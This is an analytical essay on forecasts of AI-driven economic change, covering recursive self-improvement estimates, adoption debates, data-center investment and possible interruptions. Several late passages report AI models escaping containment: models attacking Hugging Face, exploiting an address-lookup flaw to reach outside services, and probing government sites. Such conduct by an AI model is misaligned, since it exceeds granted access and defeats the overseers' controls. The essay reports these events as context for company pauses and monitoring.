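To estimate *r*, researchers compare how many times efficiency and research input doubled over the same period. If efficiency doubled three times while research input doubled twice, *r* was 1.5. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated *r* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of about 1.2. The feedback loop would fade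 at the low end of that range and run away at the high end.

The past figures may also overstate researchers' contribution to progress. AI companies bought many more chips while they were hiring researchers, so some of that progress probably came from larger experiments. If the number of AI systems doing research grew while the supply of chips stayed fixed, they would have to share the same computing power for their experiments, and might soon have more ideas than they could test. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

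### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's critique of the singularity focuses on these growth assumptions. One of his main objections is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

But the same example can support the opposite conclusion. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over those four decades, so *r* is about 5, far above the threshold. Ideas can therefore get harder to find while each doubling of researchers still yields several doublings of output. Thorstad's objection succeeds only where the difficulty rises fast enough to push *r* below the threshold, as it has in the economy as a whole, where *r* is 0.32. AI software might resemble either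 chips or the wider economy.

Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest improvements in performance. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power led to only linear growth in playing strength. However, chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies the odds in a player's favor by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already noted that his argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another, even if both rank every system in the same order. Neither chess ratings nor chess odds measure how good a system is at AI research, so this objection leaves the question open.

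His objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because research has weak links just as the economy does. Thomas Kwa of METR applies this reasoning to Anthropic's reported gains in coding, though some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions. In a simple example from a reader of Kwa's post, researchers spend half their time on coding and half on everything else, and useful research needs the two in fixed proportions. Even if coding then took no time, they could do only twice as much research.

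Research may be more flexible than that. With an elasticity of one half, AI that did an unlimited amount of nine tenths of research tasks would raise research output tenfold, or a hundredfold if people concentrated on the remaining tenth. Partial automation could therefore speed up AI progress a great deal without starting a loop that keeps accelerating. (Shortages of chips, power or money could also stop such a loop, whatever the value of *r*.)

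### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

AI already does much of the work at the companies that develop it. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so the increases may partly reflect better choices of task.

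These rates cover tasks that agents finished without help. An OpenAI study covering January to July also counted tasks where people stepped in. OpenAI had an AI system judge whether each task succeeded, and left out those with an unclear outcome. People had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Usage has grown quickly. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and in October the figure was $2,400. Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. By October, agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. These figures measure activity, some of which is worthless, and researchers complained to OpenAI about "AI slop" and the agents' judgment. But they value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up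 40 percent of their team in exchange for three months with the best agents.

Until recently, most of the important ideas behind new AI models seemed to come from people. The Rundown AI reports that researchers credited humans with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for the main stage of training.

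Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to a company index described by The Rundown AI. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises, so the figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's success rates. The index is also less trustworthy than an outside count because it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

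METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to study whether all this work makes AI improve faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

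AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. When METR included models from other developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR also had no comparison group of researchers working without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at AI's share.

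METR calls its estimate highly uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, and that other ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other developers' models.

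Agents have made progress on research tasks whose results are easy to check, but in much of AI research, people often can't tell right away whether an approach has worked, and they have to backtrack or try something unconventional. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of this kind of work. The testers gave leading AI agents the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with thousands of dollars' worth of credits for using AI models. They concluded that the agents can't yet do such research. Two papers are a small sample, but the result fits the complaints of OpenAI's researchers about the agents' judgment.

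None of this evidence settles whether *r* is above 1. An AI that takes over the routine parts of research can raise the pace of progress once, even if each later improvement takes longer. We could conclude that a loop had started only if the pace kept rising for reasons other than more chips and staff, and METR's data cover only about a year of faster progress. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) expects an AI to design its own successor by December 2028. He has seen more of Anthropic's internal evidence than outsiders have, but no company has yet published a measurement of an AI designing its successor.

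### What each mechanism assumes

The argument from manufactured labor has better support, if its condition holds. It follows from growth models that economists developed for other purposes, and it holds even if estimates of the return to research are fairly far off. But the condition is demanding. AI has to do nearly all work, including physical work, for less than people cost, and companies have to build the chips, robots and machines quickly. AI doesn't yet meet this condition. If AI stalls at half of all tasks, growth will probably be unusually good for a few decades.

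Recursive self-improvement requires much less of AI, because software research happens almost entirely on computers, inside a few companies eager to automate it. Self-improvement could therefore begin while most of the economy still looked normal. The evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up some of this work. It is less certain that the process will keep accelerating, because that requires AI to supply good ideas as well as code, and *r* to be above 1 even when chips are scarce.

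Forecasts of explosive growth by the mid-2030s usually rely on both mechanisms. Without self-improvement, AI would probably take longer to learn the last tenth of tasks, on which most of the economic gain depends.

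## Whether slow adoption keeps change gradual

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will take decades, even if laboratory progress speeds up without limit. Their reasons are that benefits and harms come mostly when people use AI for a job, rather than when AI becomes able to do it, and that people change how they work slowly.

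They don't mean that AI's effects will be minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They added "normal" to oppose the idea that AI is an exception to everything we know about technology. They expect AI to change society in ways that nobody could predict from the technology alone, as cars and social media did. They note that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots had already surprised most observers.

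### Four stages at different speeds

Narayanan divides the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. His slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay give an example of each, a way to measure it and the main things that slow it down:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Test scores | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
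| Products | AI code editors | Studies of how much the product helps professionals | Unreliability, and the work of fitting a model to a particular use |
| Early use | Individuals make simple apps | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
| Reorganization | Software made for each person or team | Economic statistics | Company structures, laws and customs |

Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of people who took the bar exam, but a lawyer's job is different from answering exam questions. The tasks whose automation would change the profession most, such as preparing a legal filing, are the hardest to test AI on because they have no single correct answer.

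Narayanan expects reorganization to take decades. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that it had not really started even in software, where people took up AI early. His model is the electrification of factories, where owners first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and got poor results. He compares those motors to the agents that AI companies call drop-in replacements for workers. Public institutions can be even slower. The *Guide* cites air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernizing it.

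### Caution where mistakes are costly

The essay's best evidence comes from work in which errors hurt people. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets a car drive in harder conditions, the driving produces better data, and the data improve the software. That took more than two decades, because a company can't let its cars crash as often as AlphaZero could lose at chess.

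Narayanan and Kapoor had also studied about fifty kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a prisoner will commit another crime. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, quotes these findings and dismisses them as a relic of the 2010s. A hospital that wanted the sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the tool to its systems and train its staff, whereas a doctor who wants advice from a chatbot only has to type a question.

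The AI Futures Project cites studies finding that 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year, and that 51 percent of government employees used it at least several times a week. The group concludes that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious ones.

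The *Guide* answers that such percentages don't show what people do with AI. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used it, but many of those uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. That is far below 76 percent, which suggests that such results depend heavily on the wording of the question.

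Even the higher figure measures early use, not reorganization. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still signs the prescription and is liable for it, and the hospital employs as many doctors as before. But early use can have large effects if the user is powerful. In April 2025, several news outlets reported that the Trump administration's tariff rates resembled what popular chatbots recommended when people asked them for a formula. The government denied having used AI. If an official did get the rates that way, a few minutes of use affected most of world trade without any institution having to reorganize first. Hours of use are therefore a better measure of how AI changes ordinary work than of how much good or damage it can do in a few offices.

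### The reliability of AI agents

People use AI for much less than it seems able to do. In the keynote, Narayanan suggests that people who try it and give up may know something about its limits that AI companies don't. Suppose an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, succeeds 70 percent of the time. If it always succeeds on the same 70 percent of tasks, a company can assign it those tasks and leave the rest to people. But if it has a 30 percent chance of failing on any task, the company has to check all of its work.

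Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference. They had each agent attempt every task five times and scored its consistency on a task as

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task gets 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. In Narayanan's example, the first agent would score 1 on every task. The second would score (1.4 − 1)² = 0.16, although both have the same accuracy.

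Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score combines how consistent an agent is, how well it copes with reworded instructions and technical faults, and how well its stated confidence predicts whether it has succeeded. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general office-style tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Accuracy rose steeply over that period, but Narayanan reports that reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and almost not at all on the general tasks.

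Two sets of tasks are a narrow basis for a claim about all work, and the test doesn't cover models from the second half of 2026. The overall score also obscures some progress that matters to employers. Recent models estimate their own chances of success noticeably more accurately, and they break rules less often, which the score doesn't count. But the results help explain why companies that readily give employees an AI assistant hesitate to let it work alone. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can be useful if someone checks its work, but disastrous if it issues refunds unsupervised. Narayanan thinks companies can currently have any two of three things in an agent: the ability to do many kinds of task, use where mistakes have serious consequences, and freedom from human supervision.

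However, AI may assist people only temporarily. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on GreaterWrong (not theahura's essay of almost the same title), draws a comparison with chess. After the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted teams of one person and one computer, and until at least 2017 he argued that they beat the best computer alone. The post estimates that the human partner no longer helped by around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess a special case because it rewards fast calculation. The post replies that AI has also far surpassed people at predicting the shapes of proteins, where speed was not what held people back. This year's results in mathematics strengthen that reply for work that a computer can check, but they are weaker evidence about work that requires someone to take responsibility.

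### Whether AI can speed up the reorganization

Even a perfectly reliable agent would leave much of a job undone. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can maintain and take responsibility for. Coding was about a third of the work, so instant coding would let the same team finish only 50% more projects. Narayanan thinks the other two parts are growing, because more code means more to plan and check.

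He also says that the number of radiologists has grown since Hinton predicted their disappearance, and that the number of human translators has stayed about the same although AI translation was already nearly as good almost a decade ago. The translator example is doubtful because the original essay lists translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses.

Narayanan claims that no laboratory result will suddenly put everyone out of work, partly because of delays outside the laboratory. Even if an AI system designed its own successor next year, testing a new cancer drug would still require thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. He expects AI to transform the economy over a couple of decades even if models stop improving now, because people will gradually remove the obstacles to using existing models.

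His critics answer that AI can remove some of those obstacles. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help cut red tape and to help with the intellectual and bureaucratic work of converting factories. The *Guide* replies that AI can't overcome obstacles in the outside world by improving its own technical design. That is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, because an AI system that drafts a permit application or retrains a company's staff is working on the outside world.

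The comparison with electricity is also weakest here, because AI can help with its own adoption in ways a motor could not. It can already rewrite old software, connect computer systems and prepare training materials. Other delays don't depend on anyone's effort. Doctors need ten years to learn whether patients survive that long, and AI can't read the many things that experienced employees know but have never written down. If reorganizing an industry takes twenty years and AI eliminates half of the work involved, the process would still take ten years. That would be fast compared with electricity, but slow enough for most people to adjust.

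Competition could speed up adoption in some industries. A new company doesn't have to reorganize, because it can design its work around AI from the start. If such companies began with 1 percent of an industry's sales and doubled their share every year, they would have 64 percent after six years. Such sustained growth is rare, but it is easier to imagine in software or advertising than in hospitals, schools and government offices, which more efficient rivals seldom force to close. Narayanan himself wonders whether the world will still need software companies once their customers can make their own programs.

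The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces adopting AI, not on its spread through the whole economy. AI companies face little regulation and are unusually good at using AI, so the usual obstacles to adoption hardly apply to the research that would produce superintelligence. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, over a year earlier than a similar event in *AI 2027*. The focus on a few early adopters is the reply's best argument, because it explains how AI could become dangerous while most workplaces had changed little. But it relies on recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a possible exception to their forecast.

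*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects more to the label "normal technology" than to the forecast of gradual change. It argues that the slowness of institutions is evidence about institutions, not about AI, and that a slow transformation can still be unlike any earlier one. It also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in expecting the labor market to be recognizable in 2035. Someone who accepts all of this can expect AI to change human life more than any earlier technology and still reject the claim that rapid change is the default outcome.

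In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani started a nonprofit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they criticize both AI executives who ignore the obstacles between a discovery and its use and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. They think people who point out that clinical trials will delay AI's medical benefits should also ask how to make the trials faster.

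Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they say that adapting will require dramatic institutional change. These views bring them closer to their critics than the word "normal" suggests. If reforms can shorten adoption delays, the delays seen with past technologies are a less reliable guide to AI, and STABL's success would make AI's effects arrive sooner.

### How much people use AI

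Both sides have argued over a survey that found 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Only 20 percent had used a personal computer three years after the first mass-market models. But most people used AI so little that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the survey left out AI that runs inside companies' own software, and probably missed the heaviest users. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that a computer cost far more than a chatbot, so comparing the numbers of users may make AI adoption look more impressive than it was.

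The same survey led to an estimate that AI had raised output per hour by 0.125 to 0.875 percent. That is a quarter of the estimated share of work hours spent using AI, which implies that people got about 25 percent more done while using it. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40 percent of all work hours to raise output per hour by 10 percent. Spread over five years, that increase would add almost 2 percentage points to annual growth, about as much as output per person normally grows each year in rich countries. So AI could noticeably speed up growth without replacing anyone, but only if use rose to many times its 2024 level within a few years.

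Access has grown much faster than use. The *Guide* reports that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that people change their habits slowly. But they add that use of these models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. Use had been low partly because people had to select the models themselves, a step OpenAI removed with one update.

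Companies show a similar pattern. About 18 percent of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data reported in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026). Gowder's summary of the note adds that more than 20 percent expected to use it in the first half of 2026. These figures understate the share of employees whose firms use AI, because they count a small shop the same as a large bank and larger firms are generally more likely to use it. For *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed executives and found that adoption was already widespread but shallow. The executives reported productivity gains, which came more from new products and higher demand than from cutting costs, but the gains the researchers could measure were smaller than those the executives perceived.

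Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, from evidence available by June, that AI use is growing rapidly but most firms use it lightly or not at all. OpenAI's researchers, who use $2,400 of AI a day, are at the other extreme. This contrast supports the AI Futures Project's point that AI companies can move far ahead of everyone else, though the figures for ordinary firms support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

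### The data-center boom and the American economy

AI's clearest effect on the economy so far comes from companies' spending on AI, not from the work AI does. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* projects that building and equipping data centers will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of American output each year. Over eight years, this adds up to about 29 percent of one year's output. Britain's spending on railways had reached about the same share of its output by 1855, but over a quarter of a century.

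Spending on this scale has raised output surprisingly little. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. But about 1 percentage point of that paid for imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output. The paper estimates that GDP was about 0.3 percent larger than it would have been without the boom. The boom began in mid-2024, so it added less than 0.15 percentage points to growth a year.

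Higher share prices added about as much to GDP as the construction did. Seven companies involved in the boom account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out, and people who feel richer spend more. Together, the construction and the higher share prices raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If both reversed, growth in the model would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, not enough for a recession. The model may understate these effects. Furman warns in *What If?*, a separate description of the simulations, that it tends to show small responses, partly because economists estimated it from calm periods.

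The boom in AI investment has not spread to most of the economy. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Construction spending on commercial and other nonresidential buildings, excluding data centers and power, dropped 13 percent in a year after adjusting for costs. If AI had already made most businesses much more productive, they would probably be investing more to expand.

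Furman's estimate leaves out any gain in productivity from using AI. He calls the early signs of one "debatable and not large". Output per hour has risen well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. But Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, trace most of the gains to a few industries. Productivity grew faster in industries that use more AI, but this explains little of the overall increase. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The economist Alex Imas is more optimistic. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he had found no sign of AI in national figures until March 2026, when a large upward revision persuaded him that gains from AI were beginning to appear.

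The labor market has changed little overall, and unemployment was still moderate as of July. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, cite early evidence that AI is affecting younger workers, mainly because firms are hiring fewer of them rather than laying them off. A hiring slowdown is easy to miss in national averages, as the ruin of the hand weavers was.

### Why weak productivity figures fit both views

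In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, now says the same of AI. Productivity figures would probably be weak at this point even if AI were about to transform the economy, though people who expect gradual change see the weak figures as confirmation.

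One reason is arithmetic, as the invented example below illustrates. AI adds 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth in the first year on both the slow and fast paths. After that, its contribution rises by 0.1 points each year on the slow path and doubles each year on the fast path.

| Year | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
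| 5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

The paths are identical for two years and differ by only 0.1 points in the third, which is too little to detect in figures that statisticians later revise.

Reorganization can also make productivity look worse before it improves. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a day, and it assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. It now produces 95 units with the same number of people, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent. The new way of working may be worth far more than the lost units, but national statistics often leave out such investments. A company reorganizing quickly can therefore look less productive than one ignoring AI.

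Weak productivity figures are poor evidence for either side, because both expect them. They do count against anyone who expected AI to have raised national productivity dramatically by 2026. Some company leaders expected this, but the more careful people who expect rapid change did not.

Other measurements could distinguish between the two views sooner. Soto and colleagues recommend comparing industries where AI can do much of the work, such as finance and information, with those where it can do little, such as construction. Productivity has generally grown faster in the first group, but it was already doing so, and the trends have not changed much. If the gap widened for several years, that would suggest AI was having an effect, though other causes could produce the same result.

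Hours of use would measure adoption more directly than the number of users, especially if surveys also recorded whether anyone checks the work. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that unsupervised agents will stay rare for years wherever mistakes have serious consequences. If many hospitals and banks let general-purpose agents make final decisions by 2029, that would be strong evidence against the view. If such use remained rare while AI's abilities kept improving, people who expect rapid change across the economy would have to explain why.

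Layoffs of experienced workers across many office jobs would suggest that AI was replacing people faster than firms could find new work for them. If young companies built around AI were quickly taking customers from older ones, the slowness of existing firms would matter less. Labor's share of national income is harder to interpret. It should fall if AI replaces workers, but it can also fall because chip and cloud companies are making large profits from the AI boom, even if no one has lost a job to AI.

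## What could prevent rapid change, and whether it would be a surprise

Slow adoption delays the effects of AI that already exists, whereas an interruption would keep companies from building better AI or from letting anyone use it. The fifth premise of the case for rapid change is that no interruption will occur. Some people go further and say that only an unexpected circumstance could prevent fast change. Yudkowsky and Soares make a weaker claim in the If Anyone Builds It supplement. They write that it would be surprising if AI sped up invention and had goals of its own "without upending the existing world order". They don't say it would be surprising if something prevented these developments, and their book calls for an international ban that would do so.

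### Abilities that nobody uses

Diminishing returns to research could prevent an intelligence explosion, but Chalmers is inclined to think the most serious obstacles are what he calls "manifestation obstacles". These would keep people or machines from using the necessary abilities even if they had them.

He can't exclude situational defeaters such as a world war or a technological accident that stops progress before human-level AI exists, or a disaster caused by AI systems. He also notes that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of a resource such as energy. He expects energy to last for many generations of AI, partly because more intelligent systems would find new ways to get it.

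The other defeaters are motivational. People may lose enthusiasm as superhuman AI gets closer, or governments may prevent it by legal, financial or military means. AI systems might also decline to build their successors, either because people designed them that way or because they realize a successor would not serve their interests. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely.

They are also hard to sustain, because everyone has to lack the motive at once. Chalmers describes a reply that a single superhuman AI eager to build greater AI could overcome everyone else's reluctance. He thinks this may well be right if that AI came first, but existing systems might be able to stop a later one. Similarly, one company or country that is determined to continue can make the others' restraint pointless unless they can stop it.

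Chalmers once discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the US government would not try to prevent superhuman AI, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. Chalmers thought active prevention was entirely possible but doubted it could succeed indefinitely.

### War, disaster and shortages

A war over Taiwan is the most obvious situational defeater today, because factories there make most of the world's advanced computer chips. AI companies could keep running the chips they own, but they would struggle to add more. Replacing the lost factories would probably take years, since the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in 2020 and began large-scale production there more than four years later. The United States already foresees this risk and has subsidized domestic chip factories since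 2022 partly because of it. A war may still be unlikely in any given year. If the chance were 1 percent a year, the chance of a war would be just under 10 percent over a decade and 63 percent over a century.

A war of that kind, or a disaster caused by AI, could prevent superintelligence and still leave the world very different. Suppose an AI system disabled a country's power grid for months and governments then banned further AI development. The intelligence explosion would not happen, but the people in that country would have lived through very disruptive change.

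A loss of funding could also prevent rapid change. Chalmers observes that the pioneers of successive AI methods made optimistic predictions that ended in disappointment. Disappointed funders cut their support in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, and each "AI winter" lasted several years. Given this history, a third should not be astonishing.

Current spending is strong evidence that companies have a motive to develop AI. Second Thoughts puts annual spending on AI data centers at about 15 times the peak of the Apollo program, and describes technology executives who see an opportunity worth trillions of dollars and won't risk being left behind. But spending on this scale will continue only while investors expect to get their money back, and they can change their minds within weeks. After they lost faith in internet companies in 2000, the Nasdaq share index took fifteen years to regain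 its peak. People still used the internet more every year, because the cables and websites were still there. A crash in AI shares would likewise leave existing models and data centers in place, so it would probably slow the growth of computing power for some years rather than stop AI.

Getting electricity and land for data centers depends partly on public consent, which many towns no longer give. On November 3, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local measure, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026), which cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. Opponents complain about utility bills, water use and air pollution, so the resistance doesn't depend on anyone's view of superintelligence, and it will probably grow as companies build more. So far its effect is local. A developer that loses a vote in one town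 can apply in the next or build abroad, which adds delay and expense but doesn't reduce the world's computing power by much. Statewide or national limits would be a more serious obstacle.

### What governments did in 2026

On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which the company had examined and considered minor. Its less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available (Fortune, 2026).

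The Commerce Department lifted the controls after a review, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) dates the company's announcement to June 30, with access returning from the next day. The interruption lasted nineteen days and affected the use of two models, while other companies carried on as before. Even if all AI progress had stopped for those nineteen days, the effect would have been small. The length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled every 3.6 months, and at that pace the pause would have left models managing tasks about 11 percent shorter than they otherwise could.

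The precedent may matter more than the delay, because the case showed that officials could in one evening, without a new law, withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government's quick reversal suggests that it did not want to go that far.

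The order is also a weaker counterexample to the West Point view than it first appears, because it restricted foreigners' access to American AI but did not tell Anthropic to stop developing it. President Donald Trump expressed the same priority in September. He had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI's dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

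The newest chip rule follows this logic too. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license for advanced AI chips that go into data centers supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Chinese developers had been renting such chips in other countries. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. That delay would be far longer than Anthropic's, but it would affect companies that are already some months behind the leaders, so the most capable models would arrive at about the time they would have anyway.

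The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is the only proposal in Congress that aims to stop the leading AI developers. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) reports that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. The bill has not become law and is unlikely to pass soon, because the president opposes slowing AI and it would probably need two-thirds majorities in both houses to override a veto.

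In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. It would target the process that most forecasts of explosive growth by the mid-2030s depend on, while still letting people use existing AI. It would be hard to enforce because AI companies already delegate so much ordinary research and programming to AI that inspectors would have to decide which of that work counts as self-improvement. A national ban would also last only as long as Congress supported it and would not bind other countries. Still, if Congress did pass either ban, it would not be a surprise.

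### Companies that pause or hold back

OpenAI has paused work twice since July. The first pause followed a cyberattack by its models on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week break in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for the latest models it planned to release. When OpenAI published it in August, the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting for more secure systems.

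The second pause ran from September 20 to October 1. Experimental models had used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to reach outside services, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge, so another such pause would not be a surprise.

Safeguards also slow research after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the models it monitors. If this applied to all of a company's computing, and its computing power doubled every year, the company would be about three months behind where it would have been without monitoring, and the delay would not grow.

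OpenAI's competitors did not stop when it did. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases but neither was stopping. All the leading companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

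A company that pauses alone can lose ground to its rivals, whatever its staff would prefer. OpenAI has therefore proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before continuing. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or how to pass it. OpenAI also wants international standards for deciding when development "should slow or stop". If companies and governments adopted such rules, long pauses would become a normal part of building AI.

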